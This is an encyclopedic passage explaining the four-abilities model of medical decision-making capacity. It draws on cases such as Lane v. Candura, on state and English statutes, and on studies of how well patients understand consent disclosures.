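# The four-abilities model of decision-making capacity and the instruments that assess it

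## What decision-making capacity is and where the four abilities came from

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. In medicine, it determines whether a patient may accept or refuse a proposed treatment or whether someone else decides for them. Clinicians in the United States most often judge capacity by the four-abilities model, which the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out in 1988. Under this model, a patient has capacity if they can understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to them, reason with it and express a choice.

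### A refusal that stood

In April 1978 doctors in Arlington, Massachusetts, recommended amputating the gangrenous right leg of Rosaria Candura, a 77-year-old widow. She agreed, withdrew her consent on the morning of the operation, agreed again around 9 May and soon refused again. Her doctors claimed that she would die within a month without surgery, according to a news-agency report from the time (NZPA, *Court battle over old woman's wish to die*). Her daughter asked a probate court for temporary guardianship, with authority to consent on her mother's behalf, and the judge granted it. The Massachusetts Appeals Court reversed that decision before the end of May in *Grace R. Lane vs. Rosaria Candura* (1978), so nobody could amputate the leg without Mrs Candura's consent.

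The patient's train of thought sometimes wandered, her sense of time was distorted, and on the weekend of 20 May she agreed to the operation again and changed her mind the next day. But she had also given reasons for refusing. She had been unhappy since her husband's death, she did not want to burden her children or live in a nursing home, she doubted that the operation would cure her, and she did not fear death. Of the two psychiatrists who testified, one thought her incompetent and the other competent, and both attributed their disagreement to philosophy. The appeal judges found no evidence that her confusion impaired her ability to understand that refusing the operation meant choosing death over life. They contrasted her with the patient in *State v. Northern*, a Tennessee case of the same year, who lost the right to make the decision herself. That patient wanted both to live and to refuse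 an amputation, and did not appreciate that she had to choose.

If a patient seems incapable and there is time, doctors should first look for a treatable cause, such as fever or sedation, as Appelbaum (2007) advises in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*. If the patient still cannot decide, doctors turn to an advance directive, in which the patient, while capable, chose a treatment or named someone to choose. Without one, they usually ask the family, and many states set the order: spouse, adult children, parents, siblings. In an emergency, doctors may treat on the presumption that a reasonable person would have consented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* cautions that even after a finding of incapacity, whoever decides should still consider what the patient wants now, and that forced treatment may fail or may lose doctors the trust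 of someone who will need their care again.

### Informed consent, and two words for one idea

Capacity matters in medicine because of informed consent, the requirement that patients have the relevant information and agree freely before doctors treat them. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) list the components that writers on the subject usually name: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. In disclosure, the doctor explains the patient's condition, the proposed treatment with its risks and benefits, and the alternatives, including no treatment. Competence is on the list because even full disclosure achieves little if the patient cannot use the information.

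The law presumes that an adult has capacity, so Mrs Candura's daughter, as petitioner, had to prove that her mother lacked it. In practice, this presumption means that doctors do not formally test most patients. Appelbaum writes that doctors assess capacity implicitly in every encounter and need an explicit evaluation only when they have a reason to doubt it. A patient's refusal of treatment often raises that doubt. The appeal judges noticed that nobody had questioned Mrs Candura's competence until she withdrew her consent.

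Writers have never agreed on how "capacity" differs from "competence". A common explanation is that clinicians assess capacity and judges determine competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this distinction fails in practice, because a clinician's finding usually has legal authority until someone challenges it, and because "capacity" is itself the legal term in Britain. Appelbaum alone has used three conventions. Berg, Appelbaum and Grisso (1996), in *Constructing Competence*, used "competence" for a court's ruling and "capacity" for a clinical assessment. In Grisso and Appelbaum's 1998 book, the "capacities" are the abilities themselves, and "competence" is having enough of them for others to honour one's decisions, whoever makes the finding. By 2007 Appelbaum was using the words interchangeably, on the grounds that neither lawyers nor doctors keep to the distinction.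 Using them interchangeably causes the least trouble for medical decisions, except where a legal system separates the two.

### What nearly everyone assumes

Despite the dispute over terminology, there is considerable agreement about capacity. Any acceptable account must recognize that most ordinary adults have capacity most of the time; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats failure to do so as sufficient reason to reject a theory. Capacity is also decision-relative, meaning that assessors judge it for one decision, at one time and in one context, and not for the person as a whole. The same patient may be too drowsy to decide after a dose of medication but able to decide before the next one.

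The abilities come in degrees, but a capacity assessment ends in a yes or no because either the patient has authority over the decision or someone else does. Under the rule of value neutrality, nobody lacks capacity merely because their values or choices are unusual. Most theorists try to secure this by judging how the patient reached the choice rather than what the choice was. A diagnosis such as dementia or schizophrenia may give an assessor grounds to look more closely, but the assessor still has to find out whether the illness undermines this particular decision. It is more controversial whether a patient should need greater ability to refuse a treatment than to accept it when refusal is more dangerous.

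Several of these ideas already appeared in the Candura ruling. The judges held that the law protected Candura's decision "whether that decision is wise or unwise", and they wanted evidence linking her senile symptoms to this particular choice.

### From disclosure to four abilities

Histories of the four-abilities model usually start with the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), although patients had by then been suing doctors over undisclosed risks for half a century. In 1959, a surgeon operated on nineteen-year-old Jerry Canterbury's spine without mentioning a risk of paralysis, which he later put at about one percent. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. The appeal judges held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, whatever the custom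 of the profession. Canterbury eventually lost his suit, according to his Valley News obituary, but the ruling became a foundation of informed consent.

The judges assumed that the patient was an adult of sound mind. They excused doctors from disclosure in emergencies when the patient was unconscious or otherwise incapable of consenting, but they gave no test for deciding who lacked capacity. Once doctors had to inform patients, someone had to determine which patients could use the information.

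Roth, Meisel and Lidz (1977), in *Tests of competency to consent to treatment*, described the tests then in use: whether the patient showed a choice, whether the choice had a "reasonable" outcome, whether it rested on "rational" reasons, whether the patient was able to understand, and whether the patient actually understood. They also found that the circumstances in which competency came up determined which elements people stressed, so whether a patient was found competent could depend on why the question was raised.

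After further proposals from other writers, Appelbaum and Grisso (1988), in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment*, named four related skills: communicating a choice, understanding what the doctors have disclosed, appreciating one's own situation and its possible consequences, and reasoning rationally about the information. They dropped the 1977 list's test of whether the choice led to a reasonable outcome. Berg and her co-authors later explained that this was because assessors would tend to judge reasonableness by what most patients choose, so the test would count against anyone with an unpopular preference. Appelbaum and Grisso also added appreciation, which had no separate entry in the 1977 list. The 1988 article limited the clinician's role to gathering information, treating the impairment where possible and deciding whether a court needed to rule.

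Over the following decade, Appelbaum and Grisso made the list usable for clinicians. For the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, researchers developed instruments to measure the abilities and used them with patients who had angina, severe depression or schizophrenia. Appelbaum and Grisso's 1998 book discusses the abilities one at a time, and the same research programme led to the MacCAT-T, a semi-structured interview that scores each ability separately.

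Appelbaum and Grisso assembled the four abilities from standards that courts and legislatures already used. They did not derive them from a theory of autonomy, although protecting autonomy is the usual justification for informed consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, theories of autonomy are too abstract to guide the design of a test, and typically so demanding that far too many ordinary decisions would fail. To support the claim that the model came from existing law, Berg and colleagues sorted American cases and statutes by the abilities they required. They found understanding in almost all of them. Reasoning appeared least often and never alone, and only three or four combinations of the abilities were in use.

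The survey by Berg and her co-authors deserves some caution because it came eight years after the model, two of its three authors had also developed the model, and all three had to interpret vague statutory language. Colorado's statute, for instance, referred to "responsible decisions", which they thought could mean appreciation, reasoning or merely a conventional choice. But the survey is not the only evidence for the model's legal origin. The Candura ruling, written ten years before the 1988 article, depended on whether Candura appreciated the consequences of refusing.

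The four abilities came from sorting legal standards into components, and Berg and her co-authors concede that this gives no firm basis for choosing among them. It is also an open question whether a patient who demonstrates all four abilities has made an autonomous decision.

### The test in England and Wales

Under section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person in England or Wales is unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate their decision by any means. The Act's explanatory notes describe the test as "functional", meaning it concerns the decision-making process itself. Inability to communicate matters only in rare cases, because even answering by blinking counts as communication. The Act applies well beyond medicine, and Cardiff University lists property and welfare decisions among those it covers.

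Both lists include understanding and communicating, but only the Act lists retention separately, and only the four-abilities model lists appreciation. Whether the two tests match depends largely on how broadly "use or weigh" is interpreted.

Berg and her co-authors thought the English approach muddled, though they were criticizing a 1995 report by the Law Commission, the law-reform body for England and Wales, rather than the Act itself. In the report, understanding meant both grasping the facts and appreciating their relevance to oneself, and using the information meant both processing it logically and acknowledging that it applied to one's own circumstances. Their counterexample was a man who refused treatment for schizophrenia because he believed that he was not mentally ill and that his brain "has been blackened". If he can repeat the facts accurately and argue logically from his own premises,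 an assessor using the four abilities would conclude that he fails appreciation, while one following the Law Commission would have to stretch the definition of either understanding or use to cover his case.

The objection concerns clarity more than verdicts, since both assessors may well find the man incapable. Berg and her co-authors also raised it nine years before the Act, and section 3 separates the steps of deciding more clearly than the definition they criticized. But section 3 still has no term for believing that the information is true of oneself.

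### The abilities in American statutes

In 1977, Idaho became the first US state to define capacity specifically for health care. Its law allowed patients to consent if a physician judged them to have sufficient "intelligence and awareness". Most other states waited until the 1990s or later. *The Statutory Codification of Decisional Capacity Standards* (Appel, 2023) lists 41 states and the District of Columbia as having a statutory definition, though some of these definitions apply only to advance directives. Ten of the 42 definitions include three or four of the abilities, 23 include two, six include one and three include none. The ability included most often is communicating a choice, which appears in 30 definitions.

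Reasoning is also rare in the state definitions. Appel names only South Carolina and Utah as explicitly requiring it, but the Maryland definition he reprints refers to "a rational evaluation" of burdens, risks and benefits, so his count is probably slightly low.

Appel reads the statutes as evidence of the model's influence. That is plausible for definitions that legislators wrote after 1988, but the model's own terms came from the law, so a shared phrase such as "appreciate the nature and consequences" doesn't show whether a statute took it from the model or the model took it from earlier law. The statutes' practical effect is clearer. Appel favours a method that gives more weight to a patient's long-held values and less to reasoned explanation, and he calculates that clinicians in 32 jurisdictions would need new legislation before they could adopt it.

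Which abilities a court requires can also decide a case. In 1992 the highest court in Massachusetts found a man with schizophrenia incompetent because he denied his illness and so could not appreciate the need for medication or the risks of refusing it. Two years later a Wisconsin court, applying a statute about understanding the advantages, disadvantages and alternatives of treatment, held that the patient did not have to appreciate the illness, so the patient's denial of it was irrelevant.

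## Understanding the information and expressing a choice

Understanding, the ability at issue in the Wisconsin case, means grasping the disclosed facts well enough to restate them in one's own words. A patient who explains her diagnosis accurately but says the doctors must have confused her with someone else has understood it. Her disbelief is assessed under appreciation, a separate ability.

### Disclosure and paraphrase

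The assessment begins with disclosure, because patients can only restate information they have been given. Appelbaum advises assessors not to assume that the treating doctor has explained everything, but to ask that doctor to go through the information again in their presence or to do so themselves. The assessor then asks the patient to describe each part of the disclosure in turn, including what would happen without treatment. *Assessment of decisional capacity*, a systematic review of capacity instruments, reports that some interviewers also check whether the patient knows that they may refuse.

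Kato, Matsuoka and colleagues (2021), in *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, used this procedure with 76 outpatients in Japan who were about to start an Alzheimer's drug. A psychiatrist explained the illness and the drug to each patient and their family. A psychologist then went through a standard script covering the diagnosis, brain shrinkage, memory loss, the slow decline towards dependence, and the drug's name, dose and effect. For donepezil, the most common prescription, the script listed two benefits (slower memory loss and longer independence) and two groups of side effects (nausea or diarrhoea, and insomnia). Going without the drug would avoid side effects and the trouble of taking it, but the disease would continue to progress.

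Assessors ask for a paraphrase because a patient can repeat a sentence without understanding it. A patient who is told "this drug may cause insomnia" and answers "it may cause insomnia" may only be echoing the sentence, while the answer "I might lie awake at night" shows that the patient knows what insomnia means. But paraphrasing also requires vocabulary and fluent speech, which some patients lack even though they have understood, so Appelbaum accepts nonverbal answers.

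### Why a patient may be unable to explain the facts

A patient may answer poorly for several reasons. A patient in pain may not have been paying attention. A patient with early dementia may follow every sentence but forget the first by the time the assessor reaches the last. After a stroke, a patient may understand the risks but be unable to find the words for them, and someone who speaks another language may need an interpreter. Assessors can separate these causes by changing the task. They can repeat the facts in a quiet room, ask about each one immediately, or let the patient point to an answer. If a rested, attentive patient still cannot convey a simple fact a moment after hearing it, the problem is probably comprehension.

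Memory appears to matter a great deal to understanding in Alzheimer's disease. Kato and colleagues found that patients who remembered more of a short story immediately after hearing it also tended to understand more of the disclosure. Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, tested 30 patients in Düsseldorf and found that understanding correlated moderately with delayed recall of a word list (r = 0.42) and more strongly with the number of animals a patient could name in a minute (r = 0.61). Naming animals depends on both language and memory, so the second correlation cannot show which of the two was failing.

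Anxiety also predicted poor understanding in the Japanese study. Patients with anxiety averaged 2.6 out of 6, compared with 3.8 for the others. Because the researchers measured both at about the same time, they could not tell whether anxiety had interfered with understanding or whether patients who were struggling to understand had become anxious. When fear seems to prevent a patient from taking in information, Appelbaum suggests bringing someone the patient knows and trusts into the conversation, which is simple enough to try whichever explanation is right.

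Some patients understand more at certain times of day. Appelbaum therefore recommends evaluating a patient at two different times, where possible, before concluding that the patient lacks capacity. The Hartford Institute for Geriatric Nursing's *Healthcare Decision Making* advises nurses to record when a patient seems clearer or more confused during the day, evening and night. It also suggests asking the patient which parts of the explanation were confusing. The answer may reveal a problem with the explanation.

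Faulty explanations are common. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) cites a review of studies from 1961 to 2006 in which only half of patients and research participants adequately understood the risks of the research, and only 44 percent understood that they could withdraw. It is implausible that half of them lacked capacity. When so many people misunderstand the same information, it is more likely that the researchers explained it badly.

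### A standard that moves with the disclosure

Assessors measure understanding against what the patient was told, so patients can pass more easily when they are given fewer or simpler facts. Kato and colleagues included only the more frequent and important benefits and risks, to make the decision easier for their patients. If another clinic listed a dozen side effects, the same patient could do worse with the same ability to understand.

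This also makes it hard to compare scores between studies. The Düsseldorf patients averaged 5.1 out of 6 for understanding and the Japanese patients 3.5, both on versions of the MacCAT-T. But the scripts differed, the Düsseldorf patients were deciding about a hypothetical treatment, and more than half of them had university degrees. Kato and colleagues avoided hypothetical decisions because people with dementia may find them confusing or frightening.

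A disclosure can be simplified only so far, because the patient still needs the facts that matter to the decision. Jerry Canterbury's surgeon did not tell him about a one-percent risk of paralysis. That omission would have made a test of his understanding slightly easier, and he could have scored perfectly without knowing about the risk.

### Experiments on better explanations

Most experiments on disclosure concern consent to research, and many of their participants were healthy volunteers whose capacity nobody doubted. Nishimura and colleagues found 39 randomized trials, published up to September 2010, that tested 54 ways of improving consent. They could pool 22 of the trials. To combine trials that used different quizzes, they divided each difference in average scores by the spread of the scores. Revised consent forms produced the largest improvement (1.73, 95 percent confidence interval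 0.99 to 2.47), followed by extended discussions (0.53, from 0.21 to 0.84). Videos and computer presentations produced a smaller improvement that could have been due to chance (0.30, from −0.23 to 0.84).

The individual trials suggest that the figure for revised forms is too optimistic. Of the 22 revised forms in the review, 15 went to people who were only imagining joining a study, and eight of those 15 significantly improved understanding. For example, *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* reports that Dresden and Levitt gave emergency patients a form written at roughly a ninth-grade reading level instead of a twelfth-grade one. Average scores rose from 72 to 88 percent. The remaining seven of the 22 forms went to people making a real decision. Only one of these significantly improved understanding, and in that trial the researchers had changed the procedure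 from opting in to opting out.

A much larger trial later supported the more cautious reading. In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017) worked with 154 clinics recruiting people with HIV for a study of when to start treatment. Half the clinics used a standard form based on a 5,927-word template, and half used a concise form based on a 1,821-word template with simpler sentences, tables and bulleted lists. Afterwards, 4,229 participants answered 16 questions about the study. In the standard group, 82 percent knew that chance would determine when they started treatment, compared with 80.2 percent in the concise group. Neither this difference nor the difference in total scores was significant.

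This result is compatible with the point that tests of understanding are easier to pass when the disclosure is simpler. The concise form still contained every required element, and both groups answered the same questions, so participants who read it had as many facts to learn as those who read the longer form. Its reading level was only about one school grade lower. Conversation may have mattered more than either form, since nearly half the clinics usually spent an hour or more explaining the study.

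Trials that added a conversation to the consent procedure had mixed but encouraging results among people making real decisions. When Aaronson and colleagues added a telephone call from an oncology nurse to the usual procedure for 230 cancer patients, average understanding was 83 percent, compared with 66 percent without the call. Tindall and colleagues gave patients with HIV an additional talk with the enrolling doctor and found almost no difference, 63 percent against 60.

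In a method called teach-back, the clinician asks the patient to explain the information, corrects any mistakes and asks again. The experiments closest to this in Nishimura and colleagues' review used quizzes. In 1983 Taub and colleagues asked elderly volunteers to repeat a quiz, up to three times, if they got anything wrong. They scored 89 percent, against 69 percent in the comparison group, though some may have learned the answers to those particular questions. Eyler and colleagues questioned patients with mental illness during the explanation and supplied the correct answers. Scores rose from 57 percent to 67 or 68, but the two comparisons included only 24 and 32 people, too few to rule out chance.

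Teach-back closely resembles the paraphrase test, so an assessor can teach and test in the same conversation. An assessor who stops at the first wrong answer learns only what the patient understood on first hearing. Kato and colleagues' psychologists repeated the explanation whenever a patient could not answer adequately. Appelbaum and Grisso had similarly written in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* that patients should have an opportunity to show their highest level of mental functioning.

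### Visual aids in early Alzheimer's disease

Vossberg and colleagues tested whether visual aids would help 30 patients with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. They first compared the patients with 30 people without dementia. After adjusting for age, sex and education, they found a significant difference only in understanding, where the patients averaged 5.08 out of 6 and the comparison group averaged 5.50.

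All the patients heard the same information about Alzheimer's disease and the treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 14 of them to also receive three aids: a brain scan showing shrinkage, a diagram of the drug's effect, and the drug in its original box. They usually spent two or three minutes on each aid, and up to ten if the patient needed longer. Patients in a pilot had called the aids helpful, but in the experiment the patients with aids averaged 4.85 for understanding and the 16 without them averaged 5.27. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.137).

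The sample was too small to show that the aids were useless or harmful, and the unaided patients already scored so high that there was little room for improvement. Vossberg and colleagues suspect that the aids were distracting or too complicated. A brain scan gives patients more to interpret and doesn't help them remember side effects. In an earlier randomized trial that they cite, an aid designed to support memory and organize the information improved the capacity of people with Alzheimer's disease to consent to research. The contrast suggests that an aid should address the patient's particular difficulty, though the two trials are too different to confirm this.

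### What counts as a choice

Expressing a choice means communicating a decision that stays reasonably stable. Appelbaum suggests asking patients if they have decided whether to follow the doctor's recommendation, and what they have decided. If the patient has not decided, the assessor asks what is making it difficult. The patient may want to know more about a risk or talk to a relative first, and neither is evidence of incapacity. A patient can express a choice without speaking, by writing, nodding or blinking.

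Most patients who can communicate find expressing a choice the easiest ability to demonstrate. Kato and colleagues' patients averaged 1.8 out of 2 for expressing a choice but 0.7 out of 2 for understanding the drug's benefits and risks. Many could say clearly whether they wanted the drug but could not adequately describe its effects. A firm yes or no is therefore weak evidence of capacity, and doctors who rely on it will fail to notice when patients agree to treatment they don't understand.

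### Changing one's mind

A choice has to last long enough for doctors to act on it. To check this, an assessor asks the same question again later, perhaps at the second evaluation, and compares the answers. *Performing capacity evaluations*, a guide for clinicians, states that a patient who vacillates or is inconsistent lacks capacity. But Appelbaum writes more cautiously that frequent reversals may indicate a lack of capacity if a psychiatric or neurological condition is causing them.

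The strict rule would have disqualified Rosaria Candura, who more than once agreed to her amputation and then withdrew consent. She was choosing between losing a leg and probably dying, and a person who fully understands such a choice may well hesitate. Appelbaum's version is better because it directs the assessor to look for the cause of the reversals.

Someone who changes their mind for a reason can usually say what changed, such as worse pain, a daughter's offer of a room, or a doctor's mention of a risk they hadn't known about. A patient who is vacillating accepts surgery in the morning, refuses it at noon and accepts it again in the evening, and cannot connect any of these answers to a new fact or a new feeling about an old one. Patients who do not remember having decided fall between the two. If such a patient chooses the same option every time someone explains the facts, their preference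 is stable.

Swedish psychiatrists interviewed for *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry* distinguished between making a decision and communicating it. A patient with severe ambivalence may be unable to decide but still able to speak clearly.

### Locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the condition to show why expressing a choice is a separate ability. Some of these patients can understand, appreciate and reason, but cannot speak, blink or move a finger. They may have reached a decision, but nobody can find out what it is, so someone else has to decide for them.

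Whether a patient can express a choice depends on the available means of communication as well as on the patient. If a locked-in patient can move an eyelid, an agreed code of blinks or a board of letters may allow the patient to express a choice. Such an aid also lets assessors test the other three abilities, which they can observe only through what a patient communicates. Without it, they may be unable to tell whether the patient's mind is intact.

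A patient using a letter board can paraphrase, though slowly. If the patient can only signal yes or no, the assessor has to ask whether particular statements are true, and a patient guessing at random would answer all five of five such questions correctly about 3 percent of the time. Asking more questions would reduce the role of luck but tire the patient. The assessor also chooses all the questions and may never ask about the patient's main concern.

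Researchers have met the same problems with patients who appear unconscious. *Empowering the voiceless* (Istace, 2022) describes experiments in which some patients diagnosed as vegetative responded to instructions with recognizable patterns of brain activity. In one experiment, Monti and colleagues used a brain scanner to get a patient's answers to yes-or-no questions. Doctors call these patients' condition functional locked-in syndrome. It differs from ordinary locked-in syndrome because the injury may also have damaged the patient's ability to understand or reason.

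Peterson and colleagues proposed adapting the MacCAT-T for these patients by presenting short pieces of medical information and asking yes-or-no questions about each. They also suggested separately testing the functions that understanding requires, such as sustained attention and the ability to form new memories after the injury. They called the adapted interview speculative. When Istace wrote, doctors were not using brain imaging to communicate with patients in ordinary care, and the law still presumed that these patients lacked capacity.

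## Appreciation and the dispute over what it means

An elderly woman has gangrenous feet, and her surgeons think she is in real danger of dying unless they amputate. She can repeat what they have told her, but she also talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. She understands the information but does not appreciate it, because she does not believe it is true of her own feet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to introduce appreciation, adding that the woman has dementia and seems confused. The example is based on a real case that Abernethy (1984) described in *Compassion, control, and decisions about competency*. The basic facts are the same as in *State v. Northern*, the Tennessee case that the Massachusetts judges contrasted with Rosaria Candura's.

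Abernethy did not think the case showed a clear lack of capacity. The evaluators had decided that the woman could not refuse the operation, and a state social service department received conditional custody of her. Abernethy questioned how they reached that finding, and argued that patients should lose the right to refuse treatment only if they are incompetent in general. Few people would now accept that standard, because a patient can manage the rest of her life well and still be deluded about her feet. Abernethy's other objection, reported by Berg and colleagues, is harder to dismiss. She stressed that hoping to recover when doctors are pessimistic is not necessarily psychotic denial. A patient who says "when my feet heal" may be deluded, hopeful, or tired of discussing amputation.

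### Rival definitions

Most writers on capacity agree that patients need some appreciation of their situation, but they disagree about how much. Grisso and Appelbaum hold that patients appreciate information if they believe it applies to them. Berg and colleagues describe appreciation as applying a neutral, general understanding to one's own situation.

Courts and legislatures often refer to the consequences of a decision instead. Ontario's Health Care Consent Act, which the Supreme Court of Canada interpreted in *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), requires patients to be able to appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding or not deciding. Appelbaum and Grisso's 1988 wording covered both believing the facts and foreseeing the consequences. The two usually go together, but a man may accept that he has gangrene and still be convinced that it will never spread beyond his toe.

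Capacity interviews differ on the same point. According to *Assessment of decisional capacity*, some instruments, including the MacCAT-T, test whether patients acknowledge their illness and the possible treatments. Others test whether patients can anticipate the possible consequences of their decision, and several test both. Two assessors can therefore report on a patient's "appreciation" after asking about different things.

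The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed a more demanding definition in their 1989 book *Deciding for Others*. They thought patients should be able to imagine what the possible outcomes would be like, including how they would feel, and use this in deciding. A patient considering an amputation would need some sense of what it is like to live without a foot.

Some writers trace appreciation to a legal requirement of "insight", which in psychiatry usually means recognizing that one has a mental illness and that one's symptoms come from it. Alaska has adopted a version of this requirement. Under a statute that Berg and her co-authors cite, a patient who denies a disorder despite substantial evidence of it fails to appreciate it, and the denial is evidence of incompetence. Appreciation, however, concerns the decision the patient faces, so a woman who denies that she has schizophrenia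 may still have an entirely realistic view of her broken hip.

The law professor Elyn Saks distinguished several tests in a 1991 article. The weakest test that involves belief requires only that patients understand the information and believe that the doctor believes it. A stricter test requires that they understand the information and form no "patently false beliefs", by which Saks meant beliefs that no evidence supports. Berg and colleagues object that the stricter test combines several abilities without identifying any of them, so clinicians would not know what to measure. Saks admitted that it is hard to establish which beliefs are patently false.

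These definitions lead to different verdicts if we add some details to the case of the woman with gangrene. Suppose she knows that her surgeons sincerely expect her to die without the operation, but thinks they are mistaken because a sore on the same foot closed up last winter. She agrees that if they were right, she would die without it. She once nursed her sister after an amputation and can describe what her sister's life was like afterwards. A psychiatrist thinks that she has mild dementia, but she insists that her memory is fine.

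| What appreciation requires | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that the facts apply to oneself (Grisso and Appelbaum) | Fails | She does not believe that her feet are gangrenous. |
| Foreseeing the consequences of the choice (Ontario's statute) | Unclear | She knows that untreated gangrene can kill, but expects to live. |
| Imagining what the outcomes would be like (Buchanan and Brock) | Passes for amputation | She saw how her sister lived after losing a foot. |
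| Having psychiatric insight | Fails | She denies that she has dementia. |
| Believing that the doctor believes the information (Saks's weaker test) | Passes | She accepts that the surgeons are sincere. |
| Holding no patently false belief (Saks's stricter test) | Depends on the evidence | The healed sore may count as some evidence for her belief. |

The woman can picture life after an amputation in detail, but she would be refusing the operation because she is mistaken about whether she needs it. Buchanan and Brock's requirement of imagination therefore makes sense only as an addition to the simpler requirement of belief. Requiring insight leads to a more plausible verdict, but for a poor reason, since an assessor can learn little about what she thinks of her feet from her denial of memory problems.

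### When a false belief amounts to incapacity

Grisso and Appelbaum did not want every patient who disbelieves a doctor to lose the right to decide. In their 1998 book, a patient lacks appreciation only if their belief is substantially irrational, results from impaired thinking or feeling, and bears on the decision. The woman's dementia would therefore matter only if it explained why she thought her feet were healing.

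Two years earlier, Berg and colleagues set similar conditions. They required a patient's denial of illness to conflict with objective evidence, which could include symptoms that met accepted diagnostic criteria and the agreement of other doctors. They also wrote that disagreement most strongly suggested incompetence when it rested on rigid beliefs that involved distortion or denial "as symptoms of psychopathology". This may be narrower than the book's condition, because panic can impair someone's thinking without being a symptom of a mental disorder.

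Both versions exclude delusions that have no effect on the decision. Berg and her co-authors describe a patient who refuses treatment because she thinks the massive discoloration of her leg is dirt, when it comes from an internal injury. She is incompetent because the delusion prevents her from evaluating what will happen if she refuses. The same delusion about a stain on the wall would not make her incompetent.

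The condition about impairment is more controversial because two people with the same false belief can receive different verdicts. Suppose that one man refuses antibiotics because he has read that they cause cancer, and another because a delusion has convinced him of the same thing. Only the second man fails. The usual justification is that ordinary adults often make decisions based on mistaken beliefs, so a test that disqualified them for it would disqualify nearly everyone. But although a diagnosis alone does not prove incapacity, the condition gives diagnosis a larger role than that rule might suggest. An assessor has to show that the illness produced the particular belief, which is difficult if, for example, a patient with dementia has distrusted surgeons all her life.

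The researchers in the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study devised a way to test how rigid a patient's belief was. Their research interview asked patients about their symptoms, how severe the symptoms were, their diagnosis, whether treatment could help their condition, whether a specific treatment could help, and whether they would improve without any. If patients saw no benefit in treatment, the interviewer asked why and then described a situation in which that reason no longer applied. For example, a patient who thought he was too ill for medication to work was asked to imagine a drug proven to help 90 percent of people with problems as serious as his. Patients could receive credit without agreeing to take the drug, and only those who still denied that treatment could have any value received none.

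This procedure separates some discouraged patients from deluded ones. However, a patient who accepts that an imaginary drug would help may still have a delusion about the real one. His answer is therefore better evidence that he can respond to reasons than that he appreciates his actual situation.

The MacArthur results support treating appreciation as more than a difficult form of understanding. Among the patients with schizophrenia whose understanding was adequate, 24.1 percent had impaired appreciation scores. The cut-off for impairment was arbitrary, so the exact percentage means little, but the researchers would have missed these patients if they had tested only understanding. It is less clear how sharply appreciation differs from reasoning. David Weisstub, who chaired a Canadian inquiry into mental competency, thought the two were indistinguishable. Berg and her co-authors replied that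 they could be distinguished in the MacArthur data, but a later factor analysis, which looks for scores that rise and fall together, grouped them.

Some patients agree to treatment for delusional reasons. In 1993, an American Psychiatric Association task force proposed that people who wanted to admit themselves to a psychiatric hospital should only have to understand that they were entering a hospital for treatment and might not be able to leave immediately. Under this standard, a man could admit himself even if he believed that ultraviolet waves from the ceiling lights would make the treatment work. The task force did not claim that he appreciated his treatment. It thought that voluntary admission carried little risk and that involuntary commitment would probably restrict his freedom more.

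### Religious refusal and distrust of doctors

A Christian Scientist who believes that only prayer can heal her may refuse an operation that surgeons consider essential. Medical evidence does not support her belief, so she might fail a test that looked only at evidence. Grisso and Appelbaum distinguish her from patients who have lost touch with reality. Under their conditions, she can pass because she learned the belief from her church and it did not result from an impairment.

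The distinction is harder to apply when a patient is both religious and deluded. In *In re Milton* (1987), an Ohio case that Berg and colleagues discuss, a woman refused treatment for uterine cancer because she preferred faith healing. She also believed, wrongly, that an evangelist who claimed to be a faith healer was her husband. The court let her refuse, reasoning that her belief in spiritual healing "stands on its own, without regard to her delusion". Berg and colleagues think the court was in effect testing appreciation, because the woman accepted that she was ill and would probably die without treatment.

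This separation is less convincing than the court suggested. Since the man in her delusion was supposed to be a healer, an assessor would want to know whether she had trusted in faith healing before she became attached to him. *Christian Science and Competence to Make Treatment Choices* raises the similar question of whether a psychiatric patient who gave a religious reason for refusing treatment chose the religion while he was competent or only during his illness. The timing is useful evidence but not conclusive, because people also convert during an illness for ordinary reasons. When a belief is unfamiliar, Practical Neurology's *Capacity Determination and Advance Care Planning* recommends considering the patient's earlier decisions and talking to family and friends, who may know whether the belief is part of the patient's culture.

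*Flexibility and Innovation in Decisional Capacity Assessment* (2024), a commentary in a journal of psychiatry and law, reports that clinicians generally set the four-abilities model aside for established communities that reject conventional medicine. For a Christian Scientist, the result is usually the same as if she had passed the test. But this exemption does not protect someone who has reached an equally sincere conviction alone. Grisso and Appelbaum's conditions are fairer to that person because they require an assessor to find an impairment behind the belief, whether or not anyone else shares it.

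Distrust of doctors requires the same care. *Assessment of decisional capacity* describes an interview with questions about whether patients doubt the treatment will work or have concerns about the doctors' intentions. A yes can have different explanations. A patient who suspects that her surgeon recommends operations for the money may be wrong without being irrational, and a patient whom a hospital has harmed has some evidence for her suspicion. A patient who believes that the surgeon is taking orders from her television is probably ill. If the explanation is unclear, the assessor can offer a second opinion from a doctor the patient chooses. This may reassure someone with an ordinary suspicion, but someone with a delusion is likely to extend it to the new doctor.

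### Disagreeing with a diagnosis: *Starson v. Swayze*

Patients can also reject a diagnosis and still appreciate their condition. Berg and her co-authors give the example of a man who objects to being called schizophrenic but accepts that he hears voices and needs medication to stop them, which are the facts that matter for his decision.

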